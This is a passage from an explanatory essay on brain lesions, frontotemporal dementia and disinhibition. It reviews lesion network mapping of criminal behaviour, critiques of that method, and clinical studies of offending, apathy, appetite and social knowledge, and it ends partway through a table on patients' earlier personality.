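If damage in many different places can lead to crime, those places may have something in common. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, searched the medical literature for patients who had committed crimes and whose brain scans were clear enough for the lesion to be traced. They found 40. In 17, the timing linked the lesion to the crimes, because the patient had no criminal behaviour before the lesion (15 cases) or stopped after treatment (two cases). Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes such as assault, rape or murder, and the others offences such as fraud and theft.

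Nine of the lesions were in the orbitofrontal cortex or the inner part of the frontal lobe, and six were in the temporal lobe. At least seven did not touch the orbitofrontal or ventromedial prefrontal cortex. No region was damaged in every patient.

The researchers then used lesion network mapping, which starts from the idea that a lesion can disturb distant regions connected to it. The method has four steps:

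1. Trace each lesion by hand from the published scan onto a standard brain.
2. Take scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest and measure how activity at the site of the lesion rises and falls with activity everywhere else. Regions that rise and fall together count as functionally connected, even if no fibres run directly between them. Regions where one rises as the other falls are negatively connected.
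3. Lay the resulting maps on top of one another, one for each patient, and look for regions that appear in all or most of them.
4. Compare the maps with those for lesions that caused other symptoms. Here there were 63 such lesions, which had caused four other syndromes.

All 17 lesion sites were functionally connected to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior temporal lobes. Sixteen were connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and to the nucleus accumbens, a deep region involved in reward. This pattern of connections differed from that of the comparison lesions.

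To find out what this network might do, Darby and colleagues compared it with regions active in published imaging studies of healthy people. The lesion sites were connected to regions people use to judge what outcomes are worth and to work out what others think, an ability called theory of mind. The lesion sites were not connected in this way to regions for empathy or for cognitive control, which includes holding back a response.

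The lesions were not linked to cognitive control, as they should have been if these patients had simply lost a general ability to restrain themselves. The result fits lost concern or lost social knowledge better. It also agrees with the monkey experiments, in which orbitofrontal damage left reversal learning intact but impaired the use of a food's current value. J.S., the violent engineer, fits the theory-of-mind part of the result less well, because he had trouble with other people's anger and embarrassment, not their thoughts.

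The result is indirect, however, because the researchers tested no patients. They inferred from healthy brains which regions the lesions would disturb, and from other healthy brains what those regions do. A region that helps people value outcomes may have several other functions, so a lesion's connection to it doesn't show that the patient valued anything abnormally.

The finding about cognitive control is also less clear-cut than it looks. Fifteen of the 17 lesion sites were negatively connected to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe that is often active when people deliberately control their behaviour. Darby and colleagues treat negative connections as meaningful when they discuss moral dilemmas. They report that the lesion sites were positively connected to regions active when people refuse to harm someone directly, and negatively connected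 to regions active when people accept harm to one person to save several. They suggest that the lesions may make patients more likely to accept such harm, as ventromedial damage did in the study by Koenigs and colleagues. If negative connections can matter for moral dilemmas, they could also matter for self-control.

### Two readings of nearly the same map

Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached a different interpretation in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*. They mapped 61 lesions that had apparently led to new aggression or related behaviour. Darby was one of the researchers, and 29 of the patients had also been in the earlier study. A computer sorted the lesions into two groups by their connections.

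In the smaller group of 14 patients, the lesions were connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, and their network resembled those linked to apathy and poor motivation. In the larger group of 47, the lesions were connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal lobes. This group included 25 of the 30 patients with recorded crimes. Its map closely resembled the earlier crime network, and it also resembled a network that other work had linked to disinhibition in frontotemporal dementia. Miller and colleagues therefore conclude that these patients may have become aggressive because their inhibition and self-control were impaired.

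Nearly the same map therefore supports lost restraint as an explanation when researchers compare it with disinhibited patients, and problems with valuing or understanding others when they compare it with tasks done by healthy people. The two explanations may be compatible, since problems with value or social understanding could have made the dementia patients disinhibited.

The case reports described the patients' behaviour in too little detail to decide between the readings. Two raters who did not know which group each patient belonged to found no differences in impulsivity, remorse, empathy or sexual behaviour. Where the reports gave enough detail, most of the aggression in both groups was impulsive rather than planned. Eleven of the 61 patients had no description of their behaviour, and Miller and colleagues included them only because their crimes were violent.

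### Whether the mapping finds anything specific

A more basic objection is that lesion network mapping may produce much the same map whatever lesions researchers put in. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) show that the procedure reduces to a simple calculation. Researchers make one table of how strongly every brain region is connected to every other in healthy people. Each lesion picks out the rows for the regions it covers, and the final map is the sum or average of those rows.

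Every study uses the same table. Some regions are strongly connected to most of the brain, so they score highly no matter which rows correspond to the lesions. The following numbers are invented, and the hub represents one such region.

| Site of the lesion | Connection to the hub | Connection to region X | Connection to region Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
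| R | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| S | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose lesions at P and Q cause theft, and lesions at R and S cause hallucinations. For both symptoms, the lesions' average connection to the hub is 0.55, and the average for every other region is much lower. A researcher who studied only one symptom would think he had found its network.

Published maps built from patients' brain lesions seem to look similar wherever the lesions are. Van den Heuvel and colleagues re-analysed 102 of these maps and found that each strongly resembled 24 others on average. For one map, based on patients who felt that they did not control their own movements, the researchers moved the lesions to random places 1,000 times. The typical correlation between the resulting maps and the original was 0.75 or higher. The researchers had the lesions for 78 of the maps, and 70 of those maps did not differ significantly from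 maps made from random lesions.

The evidence for the crime network may be somewhat stronger than this suggests, because its lesions were not scattered at random. Most were in the frontal and temporal lobes, and their map differed from that of the comparison lesions. But when lesions lie close together or in related regions, the method tends to produce the ordinary resting network that contains them. It then produces the negative connections too, because activity in some resting networks normally rises as activity in others falls. The crime map may therefore reflect little more than where the lesions were.

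To replicate their finding, Darby and colleagues repeated the mapping on the 23 patients they had set aside because the timing was uncertain, and got nearly identical results. Twenty of these patients were prisoners whose lesions were found incidentally, and some of those lesions may have had nothing to do with the crimes. If the method gives the same map for such lesions, it may be unable to distinguish lesions that cause crime from unrelated ones. Darby and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether it can.

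### A damaged connection on the right

The fibres that a lesion cuts are easier to interpret. Dolan (2025), in *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior highlight importance of white matter tract*, describes a study by Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues, including Darby and Fox. The researchers compared 17 people who began committing crimes after a brain lesion with 706 people whose lesions had caused other symptoms. They checked whether each lesion crossed the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links the orbitofrontal cortex to the amygdala and the anterior temporal lobe. They then searched 68 fibre tracts for others that were damaged unusually often, and mapped each lesion's connections to the rest of the brain.

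In all three analyses, damage to the right uncinate fasciculus had the strongest association with offending. This tract was damaged in 71 per cent of the people who had turned to crime and 14 per cent of the others. The association remained strong among the violent offenders alone. Damage to several other tracts was also associated with offending, including some between the cortex and the basal ganglia.

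This evidence largely avoids the objection to lesion network mapping, because the main comparison depends only on whether a lesion crosses a tract. But the 17 patients are probably the same ones as in the earlier study, so it isn't independent confirmation. A lesion in the right orbitofrontal cortex or right anterior temporal lobe will also almost inevitably damage the fibres that end there. The tract may be damaged so often because these patients' lesions were at one end of it or the other, in which case the loss of cortex could explain the offending.

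Even if damage to the tract is responsible for the offending, that doesn't favour lost restraint over other explanations. Cutting the tract could stop the orbitofrontal cortex from calming the amygdala, or it could equally stop emotional signals or social knowledge from reaching the orbitofrontal cortex, where they would inform a decision. Damage to this tract is also common in mania, confabulation (producing false memories without meaning to deceive) and the delusion that an impostor has replaced a relative, although the link with crime was stronger.

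### The patients nobody wrote about

All these studies depend on published cases. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*, the forensic psychiatrist Seena Fazel points out that doctors tend to write up a patient when a lesion seems to explain a crime, but not when a patient with a similar lesion never offends. The psychologist Huw Williams raises the same concern.

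A head injury also may not be the cause of a person's offending, because people who drive drunk or get into fights are more likely both to injure their heads and to break the law. This matters most for prisoners with old head injuries and much less for people with tumours, which reckless behaviour doesn't cause. Fazel adds that his group's review of 35 studies, with 1,288 participants, most often found no difference in the amount of grey matter between violent people and others. This is a reason not to treat the lesion cases as a model of violence in general, though it doesn't refute them.

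Most people with brain injuries do not become criminals, just as most of the wounded Vietnam veterans did not get into fights. Darby and colleagues cite a rate of about 9 per cent for violence or crime after traumatic brain injury. Rates in frontotemporal dementia are much higher.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 9 per cent of 1,000 people with brain lesions, or 90, go on to offend. If the figures for the right uncinate fasciculus held for them, about 64 of the 90 offenders would have damage to that tract, and so would about 127 of the 910 others. Only a third of the people with a damaged tract would offend. Even that is probably too high, because the 9 per cent includes people who would have broken the law without an injury, and because the 71 per cent rate of tract damage among offenders comes from cases that doctors chose to publish. In Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued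 by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017), Fox said that the predictive value of the crime network was still unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to follow patients from the time of the injury, whether or not they offended.

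## Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia

Dementia clinics follow patients whether or not they break the law. Their records on behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) are therefore less biased than a collection of published crimes as evidence of which changes occur together when the frontal and temporal lobes deteriorate. But doctors diagnose bvFTD largely from behaviour, so disinhibition is bound to be common among patients with the diagnosis.

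### Symptoms and diagnosis

In bvFTD, abnormal proteins build up inside nerve cells, and the frontal and temporal lobes gradually shrink. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 45 and 65. The review *Frontotemporal Dementia, Where Do We Stand?* lists six core features: disinhibition, apathy, loss of empathy, changed eating, repetitive behaviour and impaired executive functions (the abilities used to plan, switch between tasks and keep a rule in mind). A patient must show at least three for a diagnosis. In *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia*, Mueller, Scherf and colleagues (2025) recorded the signs of each feature in 87 patients at German clinics, and the table gives the main ones.

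| Feature | Sign | Patients, out of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinhibition | Socially inappropriate behaviour | 52 |
| Disinhibition | Loss of manners or decorum | 46 |
| Disinhibition | Impulsive, rash or careless actions | 58 |
| Apathy | Apathy | 63 |
| Apathy | Inertia | 50 |
| Loss of empathy | Less response to people's needs and feelings | 61 |
| Loss of empathy | Less social interest or personal warmth | 58 |
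| Repetitive behaviour | Complex, compulsive or ritualistic behaviour | 22 |
| Changed eating | Altered food preferences | 41 |
| Changed eating | Binge eating or drinking more alcohol | 25 |
| Executive functions | Poor results on executive tasks | 77 |

Disinhibited patients may insult people, make explicit sexual remarks, tell strangers private things, gamble or overspend. Their warmth, initiative and interest in other people also fade. *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* describes a 53-year-old physiotherapist who began to make sexual jokes, devour ice cream and drink more, and lost interest in looking after himself.

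Apathy was more common in the German patients than any single sign of disinhibition. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the disease releases a person's urges, because an apathetic patient seems to have fewer urges than before.

### Two kinds of disinhibition

Magrath Guimet and colleagues call disinhibition an umbrella term because doctors use it for many kinds of disruptive or immoral conduct that may have different causes in the brain. Broad questionnaires can hide these differences by combining all such conduct into one score, so a man who hugs strangers may get the same score as a man who spends his savings on a whim.

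Doctors also have to know the person's history and culture to judge whether an act is a symptom. People in much of Latin America greet near-strangers with a kiss or a hug, which might look highly inappropriate in Britain or the United States. Someone with a psychiatric disorder may always have behaved in ways that others find improper, whereas bvFTD markedly changes how a person behaves. This distinction is imperfect, since many carriers of the mutations that cause the disease have psychiatric symptoms years before they meet the criteria for bvFTD.

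Paholpak and colleagues, in work reviewed by Magrath Guimet and colleagues, used a behaviour questionnaire to divide disinhibition into two types, person-based disinhibition and impulsivity. Person-based disinhibition means breaching social norms and other people's boundaries, such as by asking a stranger about private matters. Impulsivity is a failure to hold back an action. In brain scans, person-based disinhibition was associated with changes in the left superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the temporal lobe, and impulsivity with changes in the right orbitofrontal cortex.

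Some impulsive behaviour has no obvious drive behind it. Magrath Guimet and colleagues give the example of a patient who gets up during an interview, changes the subject and keeps asking whether he can leave, although he doesn't seem anxious and the topic isn't upsetting. They suggest that he can't sustain the effort of a conversation. His behaviour is more like Gage abandoning his plans than like an appetite no longer held in check.

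The evidence for separating person-based disinhibition from impulsivity is stronger than the evidence for which brain regions are involved in each. Magrath Guimet and colleagues link person-based disinhibition to the anterior temporal lobe and orbitofrontal cortex, and impulsivity to the upper part of the prefrontal cortex. Paholpak's scans instead linked the orbitofrontal cortex to impulsivity.

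*Grey and White Matter Clinico-Anatomical Correlates of Disinhibition in Neurodegenerative Disease* examined 12 people with bvFTD and nine with another disease that affects the prefrontal cortex. In the more disinhibited patients, the cortex was thinner in the right orbitofrontal region, the right insula (a fold hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes) and a strip of the right temporal lobe near the hippocampus. The study found no link between disinhibition and the thickness of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

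The same study also implicated the right uncinate fasciculus, the bundle of fibres that lesions had often damaged in patients who turned to crime. *Disinhibition in dementia related to reduced morphometric similarity of cognitive control network* proposes that disinhibition is worst when disease damages both the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, or disconnects them. If so, it may be a mistake to look for a single region responsible for restraint. But as with the lesions that led to crime, a broken connection doesn't show whether the patient lost restraint or concern.

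### Crime

Liljegren and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in San Francisco for criminal behaviour that began during the illness. They found it in 64 of 171 people with bvFTD (37 per cent) and 42 of 545 with Alzheimer's disease (8 per cent). The rate was 27 per cent in semantic dementia, a related disease that starts in the anterior temporal lobes and destroys knowledge of what words and things mean.

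Clinical diagnoses can be wrong, so Liljegren's group later studied 220 Swedish patients with autopsy-confirmed disease in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*. The review *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* gives the rates.

| | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
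| Criminal behaviour | 42% | 14.9% |
| Socially inappropriate behaviour | 74.8% | 56.4% |
| Repeated offending, among those who offended | 82% | 53.3% |

More than half of the patients with Alzheimer's disease also behaved inappropriately, although that disease typically begins with memory loss. According to the review, many of their offences result from confusion and poor judgement, as when someone trespasses because he is lost. Inappropriate behaviour in dementia, even when it is illegal, therefore need not involve a released urge.

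These rates depend heavily on how doctors collect the information. In the German registry that Mueller and colleagues used, doctors recorded criminal behaviour in only 29 of 475 people with bvFTD, or 6 per cent. Brain scans were available for 21 of those 29 but for only 66 of the other 446, so the rate among scanned patients was 24 per cent. Perhaps researchers were more likely to hear about offences by the patients they studied most closely. If so, 6 per cent is too low, and 24 per cent may be too high or too low for bvFTD in general.

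Of the 21 scanned offenders, 17 had stolen something, 8 had broken traffic laws, 4 had been physically violent and 4 had committed sexual assault, with some in more than one group. Sex and aggression, the drives that feature most in accounts of release, evidently lay behind a minority of the offences. A theft may express greed, but a patient can also steal because he takes whatever is in front of him, like Lhermitte's patients with utilization behaviour.

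Mueller and colleagues compared the 21 offenders with the 66 other scanned patients.

| | Offenders | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Socially inappropriate behaviour | 18 of 21 | 34 of 66 |
| Impulsive, rash or careless actions | 18 of 21 | 40 of 66 |
| Apathy | 11 of 21 | 52 of 66 |
| Less response to people's needs and feelings | 16 of 21 | 45 of 66 |
| Average score for verbal fluency | 16.3 | 10.6 |

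All these differences were statistically significant except the one in response to other people's needs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that disinhibition is the main driver of crime in these patients. Their reasoning is partly circular, because a doctor who knows that a patient steals will naturally record his behaviour as inappropriate. People close to 66 of the patients also answered a questionnaire about them. Their answers indicated somewhat more disinhibition in the 13 offenders among them, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

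The finding about apathy is more informative, because a theft would not lead a doctor to record less apathy. A patient who steals must still want something and get up to take it. The offenders also produced more words on the fluency test, which suggests that they had kept more initiative. A patient seems most likely to offend when the disease has weakened his reasons for holding back but left him enough energy to act. However, the comparison covered 16 diagnostic signs, and chance alone would produce about one significant difference among that many, so the result for apathy needs repeating.

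### How the symptoms change over time

*Criminal minds in dementia*, a review that pools studies from several countries, finds that early in the disease, before diagnosis, criminal behaviour is more common than in the general population, and that it declines afterwards. If the disease steadily weakened a restraint, offending should instead increase as the brain shrinks.

Disinhibition seems to keep getting worse as the disease goes on. In *Patterns and Trajectories of Behavioral and Neuropsychiatric Symptoms in Frontotemporal Dementia*, Marth, Martinez-Murcia and colleagues (2026) studied 314 people, 152 with bvFTD and the rest with related diseases that first affect language. Carers rated 12 symptoms, and the researchers used principal component analysis to find symptoms that tended to rise and fall together across patients. One group consisted of irritability, aggression, disinhibition,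 euphoria and anxiety. These "active" symptoms became more severe with the years since onset and were worst in men with bvFTD.

Both findings can be true, because after a diagnosis a patient may lose his driving licence and go out only with his family, or become too disorganised to commit an offence. Crime depends on opportunity and ability, so a falling crime rate doesn't show that self-control is recovering.

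The upward trend in active symptoms comes largely from comparing different people at different stages rather than following the same people over time, because half of the bvFTD patients had less than about ten months of follow-up. Many patients also dropped out, probably those who were most ill.

### Appetites that grow and appetites that fade

Changed eating is one of the clearest signs of bvFTD. One patient's first symptom, described in *Frontotemporal disorders*, was eating about a gallon of ice cream a day. *Binge eating is associated with right orbitofrontal-insular-striatal atrophy in frontotemporal dementia* (Woolley et al., 2007) reports an experiment in which patients with various brain diseases could eat as much as they liked. The patients who binged all had frontotemporal dementia, and they kept eating large amounts after saying they were full, which suggests that unrestrained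 hunger does not explain their overeating.

A person who eats past fullness is no longer acting on hunger. Information about the body's needs seems to have lost its influence on behaviour, as in Rudebeck and colleagues' monkeys, which kept choosing a food they had just filled up on. A patient might also keep eating because food is on the table, or because it still tastes good. Since the experimenters provided the food, the test can't show whether these patients would have sought more. Nearly half of the German patients had altered food preferences, which is better evidence that some patients come to want certain foods more.

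Marth and colleagues found that changes in appetite in bvFTD went together with apathy, poor sleep and aimless repetitive movement, not with aggression and other disinhibited behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between appetite and the "passive" group of symptoms was 0.80, compared with 0.17 for the active group. If bvFTD released drives in general, overeating should have gone together with the aggression and disinhibition.

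In *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates*, Rouse, Husain and colleagues (2025) used more detailed questionnaires and found a different grouping. Eating changes were grouped with low mood, strange beliefs and abnormal behaviour, in a dimension separate from apathy. How eating changes are grouped therefore depends on the questions researchers ask, and neither result firmly links them to a general release of drives.

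Sexual behaviour fits such a release even less well. Mendez and Shapira (2013), in *Hypersexual Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia*, found hypersexuality in only six of 47 people with bvFTD. Loss of sexual interest and affection is more common, according to Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Sexual Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia*. The six hypersexual patients were much more interested in sex than before their illness, sought it out, and were excited by things that had not excited them before. These changes suggest a stronger urge. Restraint was probably weaker too, because all six were disinhibited in other ways.

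Apathy and loss of sexual interest often occur in patients who are also rude or impulsive. Marth and colleagues found active symptoms in 81 per cent of people with bvFTD and passive symptoms in 86 per cent, so at least 67 per cent must have had both. Removing a restraint can't by itself weaken a drive, so the release account alone can't explain these patients.

A defender of the account could say that the disease destroys the source of a drive as well as the restraint on it. Jackson expected a lesion to remove some functions while releasing others, and one of the brain networks that bvFTD damages includes the hypothalamus. This may well be true, but any mixture of stronger and weaker drives would then fit the account. The account would become testable if researchers could predict from the state of the hypothalamus, for example, which patients would lose interest in sex.

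A person can also act on a drive that the disease has weakened. In the invented sum used earlier, suppose the disease cuts a man's urge from 4 to 1 and removes both concern and restraint. The total rises from −1 to +1, so he acts. A man who has largely lost interest in sex may therefore still make a crude remark to a waitress. Release is compatible with apathy as long as the disease weakens concern and restraint more than it weakens the drive.

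A loss of concern may explain both symptoms more simply. *Prevalence, treatment, and neural correlates of apathy in different forms of dementia* describes a study by Wong and colleagues (2022), who found that patients with more emotional apathy were worse at learning from social rewards. Someone who no longer finds a smile rewarding has less reason to seek company, and if he also no longer minds a frown, he has less reason to behave well around others. The study directly supports only the link with apathy, so extending it to disinhibition is still a guess.

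The anatomy of apathy is clearer than that of disinhibition. In scans of 134 people, Marth and colleagues found that passive symptoms, such as apathy, were associated with shrinkage in the frontal lobes, the cingulate cortex and several deep structures. They had expected active symptoms, such as disinhibition, to be associated with shrinkage in areas including the right prefrontal cortex, but found no such association in any region.

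### Whether patients know the rule

Mendez, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Acquired Sociopathy and Frontotemporal Dementia*, asked patients about their own offences. Of 28 people with frontotemporal dementia, 16 had committed acts such as assault, unwanted sexual approaches or traffic violations, compared with two of 28 people with Alzheimer's disease. The patients with frontotemporal dementia knew what they had done and that it was wrong, but said they could not stop themselves. They also claimed to feel remorse, but didn't act on it or seem worried about the consequences.

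If these patients could state the rule they had broken, they still had some knowledge of it. Their claim that they couldn't stop suggests they had lost restraint, but they were also indifferent to the consequences, which suggests they had lost concern. A second study, *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Mendez, Anderson and Shapira, 2005), favours a loss of concern. It found that patients still knew which acts were right and wrong, and could reason about a moral dilemma that aroused little emotion. They judged abnormally when the dilemma involved personally harming someone, which normally provokes strong feeling.

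Self-reports should be treated with particular caution in this disease. Rouse and colleagues asked patients and carers to rate the patients' apathy. Carers described severe apathy in bvFTD, but the patients rated themselves about the same as healthy people did. Among healthy people, the two ratings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.71. In bvFTD the correlations were between 0.17 and 0.25, weak enough to have arisen by chance. A patient who can't tell that he has become apathetic may also be wrong about whether he feels guilty or whether he tried to stop.

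His knowledge of the rule is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on insight into himself. But like EVR, he may know the rule when a doctor asks and still fail to use it in daily life.

### Social knowledge and the anterior temporal lobe

Controlled semantic cognition is a theory meant to explain failures of this kind. "Semantic" here refers to meaning in general, not only the meaning of words. Magrath Guimet and colleagues describe two systems.

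The representational system stores concepts. Specialised regions, the "spokes", handle sights, sounds, words, faces and feelings, and a "hub" in both anterior temporal lobes combines them. The concept of a funeral, for example, brings together dark clothes, quiet voices, grief and expectations about behaviour. A second system, in parts of the prefrontal cortex and the region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, retrieves whatever is relevant at the moment. A mourner who knows a joke about the dead man needs this system to bring the widow's feelings to mind before he tells it.

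Damage to either system could lead a patient to joke at a funeral. A patient with a damaged hub may no longer understand what a funeral is or why people are sad, while one with a damaged control system still has this knowledge but doesn't use it in time. The theory therefore attributes the loss of social knowledge to hub damage, and control damage explains how a patient could state a rule correctly and then break it.

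Semantic dementia is the natural test, because it damages the hub. It often causes disinhibition early. Another form of frontotemporal dementia, which makes speech halting and affects the frontal lobes more than the temporal lobes, tends to cause milder disinhibition, mainly impulsivity. This is roughly what the theory predicts. But semantic dementia also spreads into the prefrontal cortex, so its effects on behaviour may not come from the temporal lobes.

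Rouse and colleagues tested the theory in 26 people with bvFTD, 21 with semantic dementia and 18 healthy volunteers. Carers answered three questionnaires about behaviour. The patients took tests of general knowledge, executive function and social knowledge, which included recognising emotions, famous people, social norms and sarcasm. The researchers also had brain scans of 33 of the patients.

The team looked for behaviours typical of one disease or the other. Of 45 items on the main questionnaire, 25 were significantly more common in bvFTD, and none was more common in semantic dementia. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the worst possible score.

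| Area of behaviour | bvFTD | Semantic dementia | Healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 55 | 21 | 4 |
| Eating habits | 61 | 31 | 1 |
| Motivation | 72 | 32 | 2 |
| Repetitive behaviour | 60 | 47 | 7 |

The two diseases thus differed in degree, not in kind, at least on these questionnaires. If losing social knowledge caused a distinct kind of bad behaviour, semantic dementia should have shown it. Tests of meaning and executive function distinguished the diseases much better than behaviour did.

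Rouse and colleagues found no association between the severity of behavioural changes and either loss of knowledge or shrinkage of the anterior temporal lobes. More apathetic patients had poorer executive function and less tissue in the anterior cingulate cortex, although the link to this region appeared only after the researchers adjusted for total shrinkage. For "challenging behaviours", the dimension that included abnormal behaviour, they found no related brain region and no related test result, whether for executive function or knowledge.

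The patients with semantic dementia did worse than the bvFTD patients on direct tests of social ability, yet their carers reported milder changes in behaviour. This is a serious problem for the view that lost social knowledge is the main cause of disinhibition in bvFTD. If it were, the patients with semantic dementia should have shown the larger changes in behaviour.

Rouse and colleagues, who had proposed a social version of the theory, reply that the questionnaires may miss the mistakes people make when they no longer understand a situation. This is plausible, since a carer may notice a stolen wallet more readily than a misunderstood joke. The researchers point out that combining many behaviours into a few dimensions could hide a specific link between lost knowledge and social disinhibition. The patients had also been ill for about six years on average, so two diseases that looked different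 at first could have become more alike as the damage spread.

The results also give little support to the idea of a general brake. If such a brake had failed, patients with more challenging behaviour should also have had poorer executive function, since executive tests include giving up an old response. The analysis found no such connection, but with only 46 patients it could have missed a modest one.

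Mueller and colleagues' scans seem at first to support lost knowledge as an explanation for offending. The 21 offenders had less tissue in the left temporal lobe than the other bvFTD patients, especially around the hippocampus and towards the front of the lobe. Among 56 patients whose brain activity was recorded at rest, the offenders also had weaker connections between part of this lobe and frontal regions involved in movement and executive control. Earlier work had mostly associated offending in bvFTD with the right temporal lobe.

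But the offenders named pictures about as well as the others, scoring 12.0 against 12.4 out of 15, so their greater loss of temporal tissue had not noticeably reduced that sort of knowledge. A stronger objection is that patients with semantic dementia had even less tissue in the left temporal lobe than the offenders, yet the registry listed criminal behaviour in only two of 119. It listed one offender among 24 patients whose disease was concentrated in the right anterior temporal lobe. Loss of temporal tissue is therefore not enough to make a patient offend. It may matter mainly when the frontal lobes are also failing, or because it disrupts their connections.

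The very low German figure for semantic dementia is uncertain, since Liljegren and colleagues found offending in 27 per cent of patients with the disease in San Francisco. The German doctors seem to have recorded fewer offences in both diseases. Even so, both studies found a higher rate in bvFTD, which damages social knowledge less than semantic dementia does.

### Disinhibition in a waiting room

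Questionnaires depend on what carers notice and remember. In the ECOCAPTURE project, researchers in Paris avoided this problem by filming patients with hidden cameras in a room furnished like a medical waiting room. Paris Brain Institute's *Towards better management of disinhibition in frontotemporal dementia* (2023) describes a study of 23 people with bvFTD and 24 healthy volunteers. Each spent 45 minutes in the room, which contained games, magazines, food, drinks and other objects. For most of that time they could do as they liked. In the last part they had to fill in a questionnaire whose answers they could find by exploring the room.

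The researchers sorted disinhibited behaviour into three types:

- compulsivity, such as opening and closing a window for no purpose or persisting with a tap that doesn't work
- impulsivity, such as suddenly shouting, laughing or dancing
- social disinhibition, such as insults, excessive familiarity or ignoring the experimenter's instructions

Everyone showed some disinhibition, including the healthy volunteers, who believed they were alone. The patients showed much more, particularly social disinhibition. The institute takes this as a sign that disinhibition lies on a spectrum from normal to pathological.

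The volunteers' behaviour gives the release account some support, because healthy people evidently have some of these tendencies and act on them more freely without an audience. But a person who dances in an empty room breaks no rule, so he may have had nothing to hold back. The volunteers' behaviour is weaker evidence about insults and overfamiliarity, which require someone else to be present or at least listening.

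The patients tended to do nothing unless someone encouraged them. An earlier ECOCAPTURE study, *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, compared 14 patients with 14 healthy people during their first minutes in the room and identified reduced exploration as a sign of apathy. In the later study, the more active patients were less socially disinhibited, although a person with newly released drives might be expected to go straight for the food and games. Activity may have protected these patients, or they may have been less ill.

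The most important result is that the patients became far less impulsive while working on the questionnaire. If bvFTD had completely destroyed the process that stops impulsive acts, they should have kept shouting and laughing during the task.

The process may instead have survived in a weakened state and needed a clear goal to activate it. Or the task may have reduced impulsivity without any inhibition. On the competition account of Munakata and colleagues, the questionnaire would have strengthened one course of action enough to outcompete the others. A patient with nothing to do has no such goal, so whatever comes to mind meets little competition. A failure to generate goals would then explain how the same person can be both apathetic and impulsive.

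The result may also have more ordinary explanations. The questionnaire always came at the end, when patients may have been tired or used to the room. Patients also have less opportunity to dance while reading and writing. The experimenter's request may have worked like a companion's supervision, which can improve behaviour whatever the underlying cause. Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by giving half the patients the questionnaire first, and by comparing a meaningful task with one that only occupies their hands.

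A related study, *An ecological approach to identify distinct neural correlates of disinhibition*, observed 17 patients and 18 healthy people in a similar setting. The patients were more compulsive and more socially disinhibited. According to the Paris Brain Institute, compulsivity and social disinhibition were associated with different patterns of shrinkage in the frontal and temporal lobes. We would not expect this difference if the disease damaged a single restraint on behaviour. A task that reduces impulsivity may also do little for a patient whose main problem is performing rituals or insulting people.

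The institute suggests familiar activities such as cooking, gardening or an old hobby, and warns that tasks beyond a patient's abilities could worsen symptoms. This advice resembles the written list that helped the brain-injured young woman whom Macmillan and Lena compared to Gage. The ECOCAPTURE researchers still have to repeat their results in more patients and find out how long the benefit lasts.

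## Whether the behaviour was there before the illness

Hidden cameras can record what a patient does now, but not whether he had the same urge before the illness. For most of the patients discussed so far, the only evidence of earlier urges is testimony, such as a relative's description of J.S. or the schoolteacher's account of himself.

People who say that a behaviour "was there all along" may also mean quite different things.

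| What existed before | Example | What would show it | What follows about this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| An urge common to the species | Anger at being obstructed | The same reaction in other people, babies or animals | Nothing that isn't true of everyone |
| An urge particular to the person | A longing to hit one colleague | A diary, a confession or an earlier attempt | He wanted this and held back |
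| A bare capacity | Being able to throw a punch | He does it once something prompts him | He was able to do it |

The cats that raged without a cortex are good evidence of an urge, or at least a reaction, common to the species. They don't show that any particular cat had wanted to bite before it lost its cortex. Similarly, a mild man who hits a nurse after a head injury probably used a circuit that everybody has, but that doesn't mean he was angrier than other people before the injury. Being able to do something is even weaker evidence of a restrained wish to do it, since almost any adult could undress in the street and very few want to.

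The claim that brain damage reveals what someone is really like requires that the person already had an urge particular to them. Its supporters often offer evidence about people in general instead, or about what the patient turned out to be capable of.

### Personality twenty years earlier

Families often tell neurologists that a patient with bvFTD was unsociable long before the illness. Vinceti, Carbone and colleagues (2023), in *The association between lifelong personality and clinical phenotype in the FTD-ALS spectrum*, tested this at clinics in Modena, Italy, with 27 people who had bvFTD and 13 who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a related disease that mainly destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. For each patient, a carer who had known them for at least 20 years completed a 240-item personality questionnaire twice, once about the patient now and once about them 20 years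 earlier. The table gives average scores for bvFTD and for a reference sample of 727 Italians.

| Trait | bvFTD, 20 years earlier | bvFTD, now | Reference sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 160.4 | 158.5 | 156.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 166.8 | 142.7 | 162.2 |
| Extraversion | 136.6 | 119.5 | 152.7 |
| Openness to experience | 133.9 | 127.1 | 162.7 |

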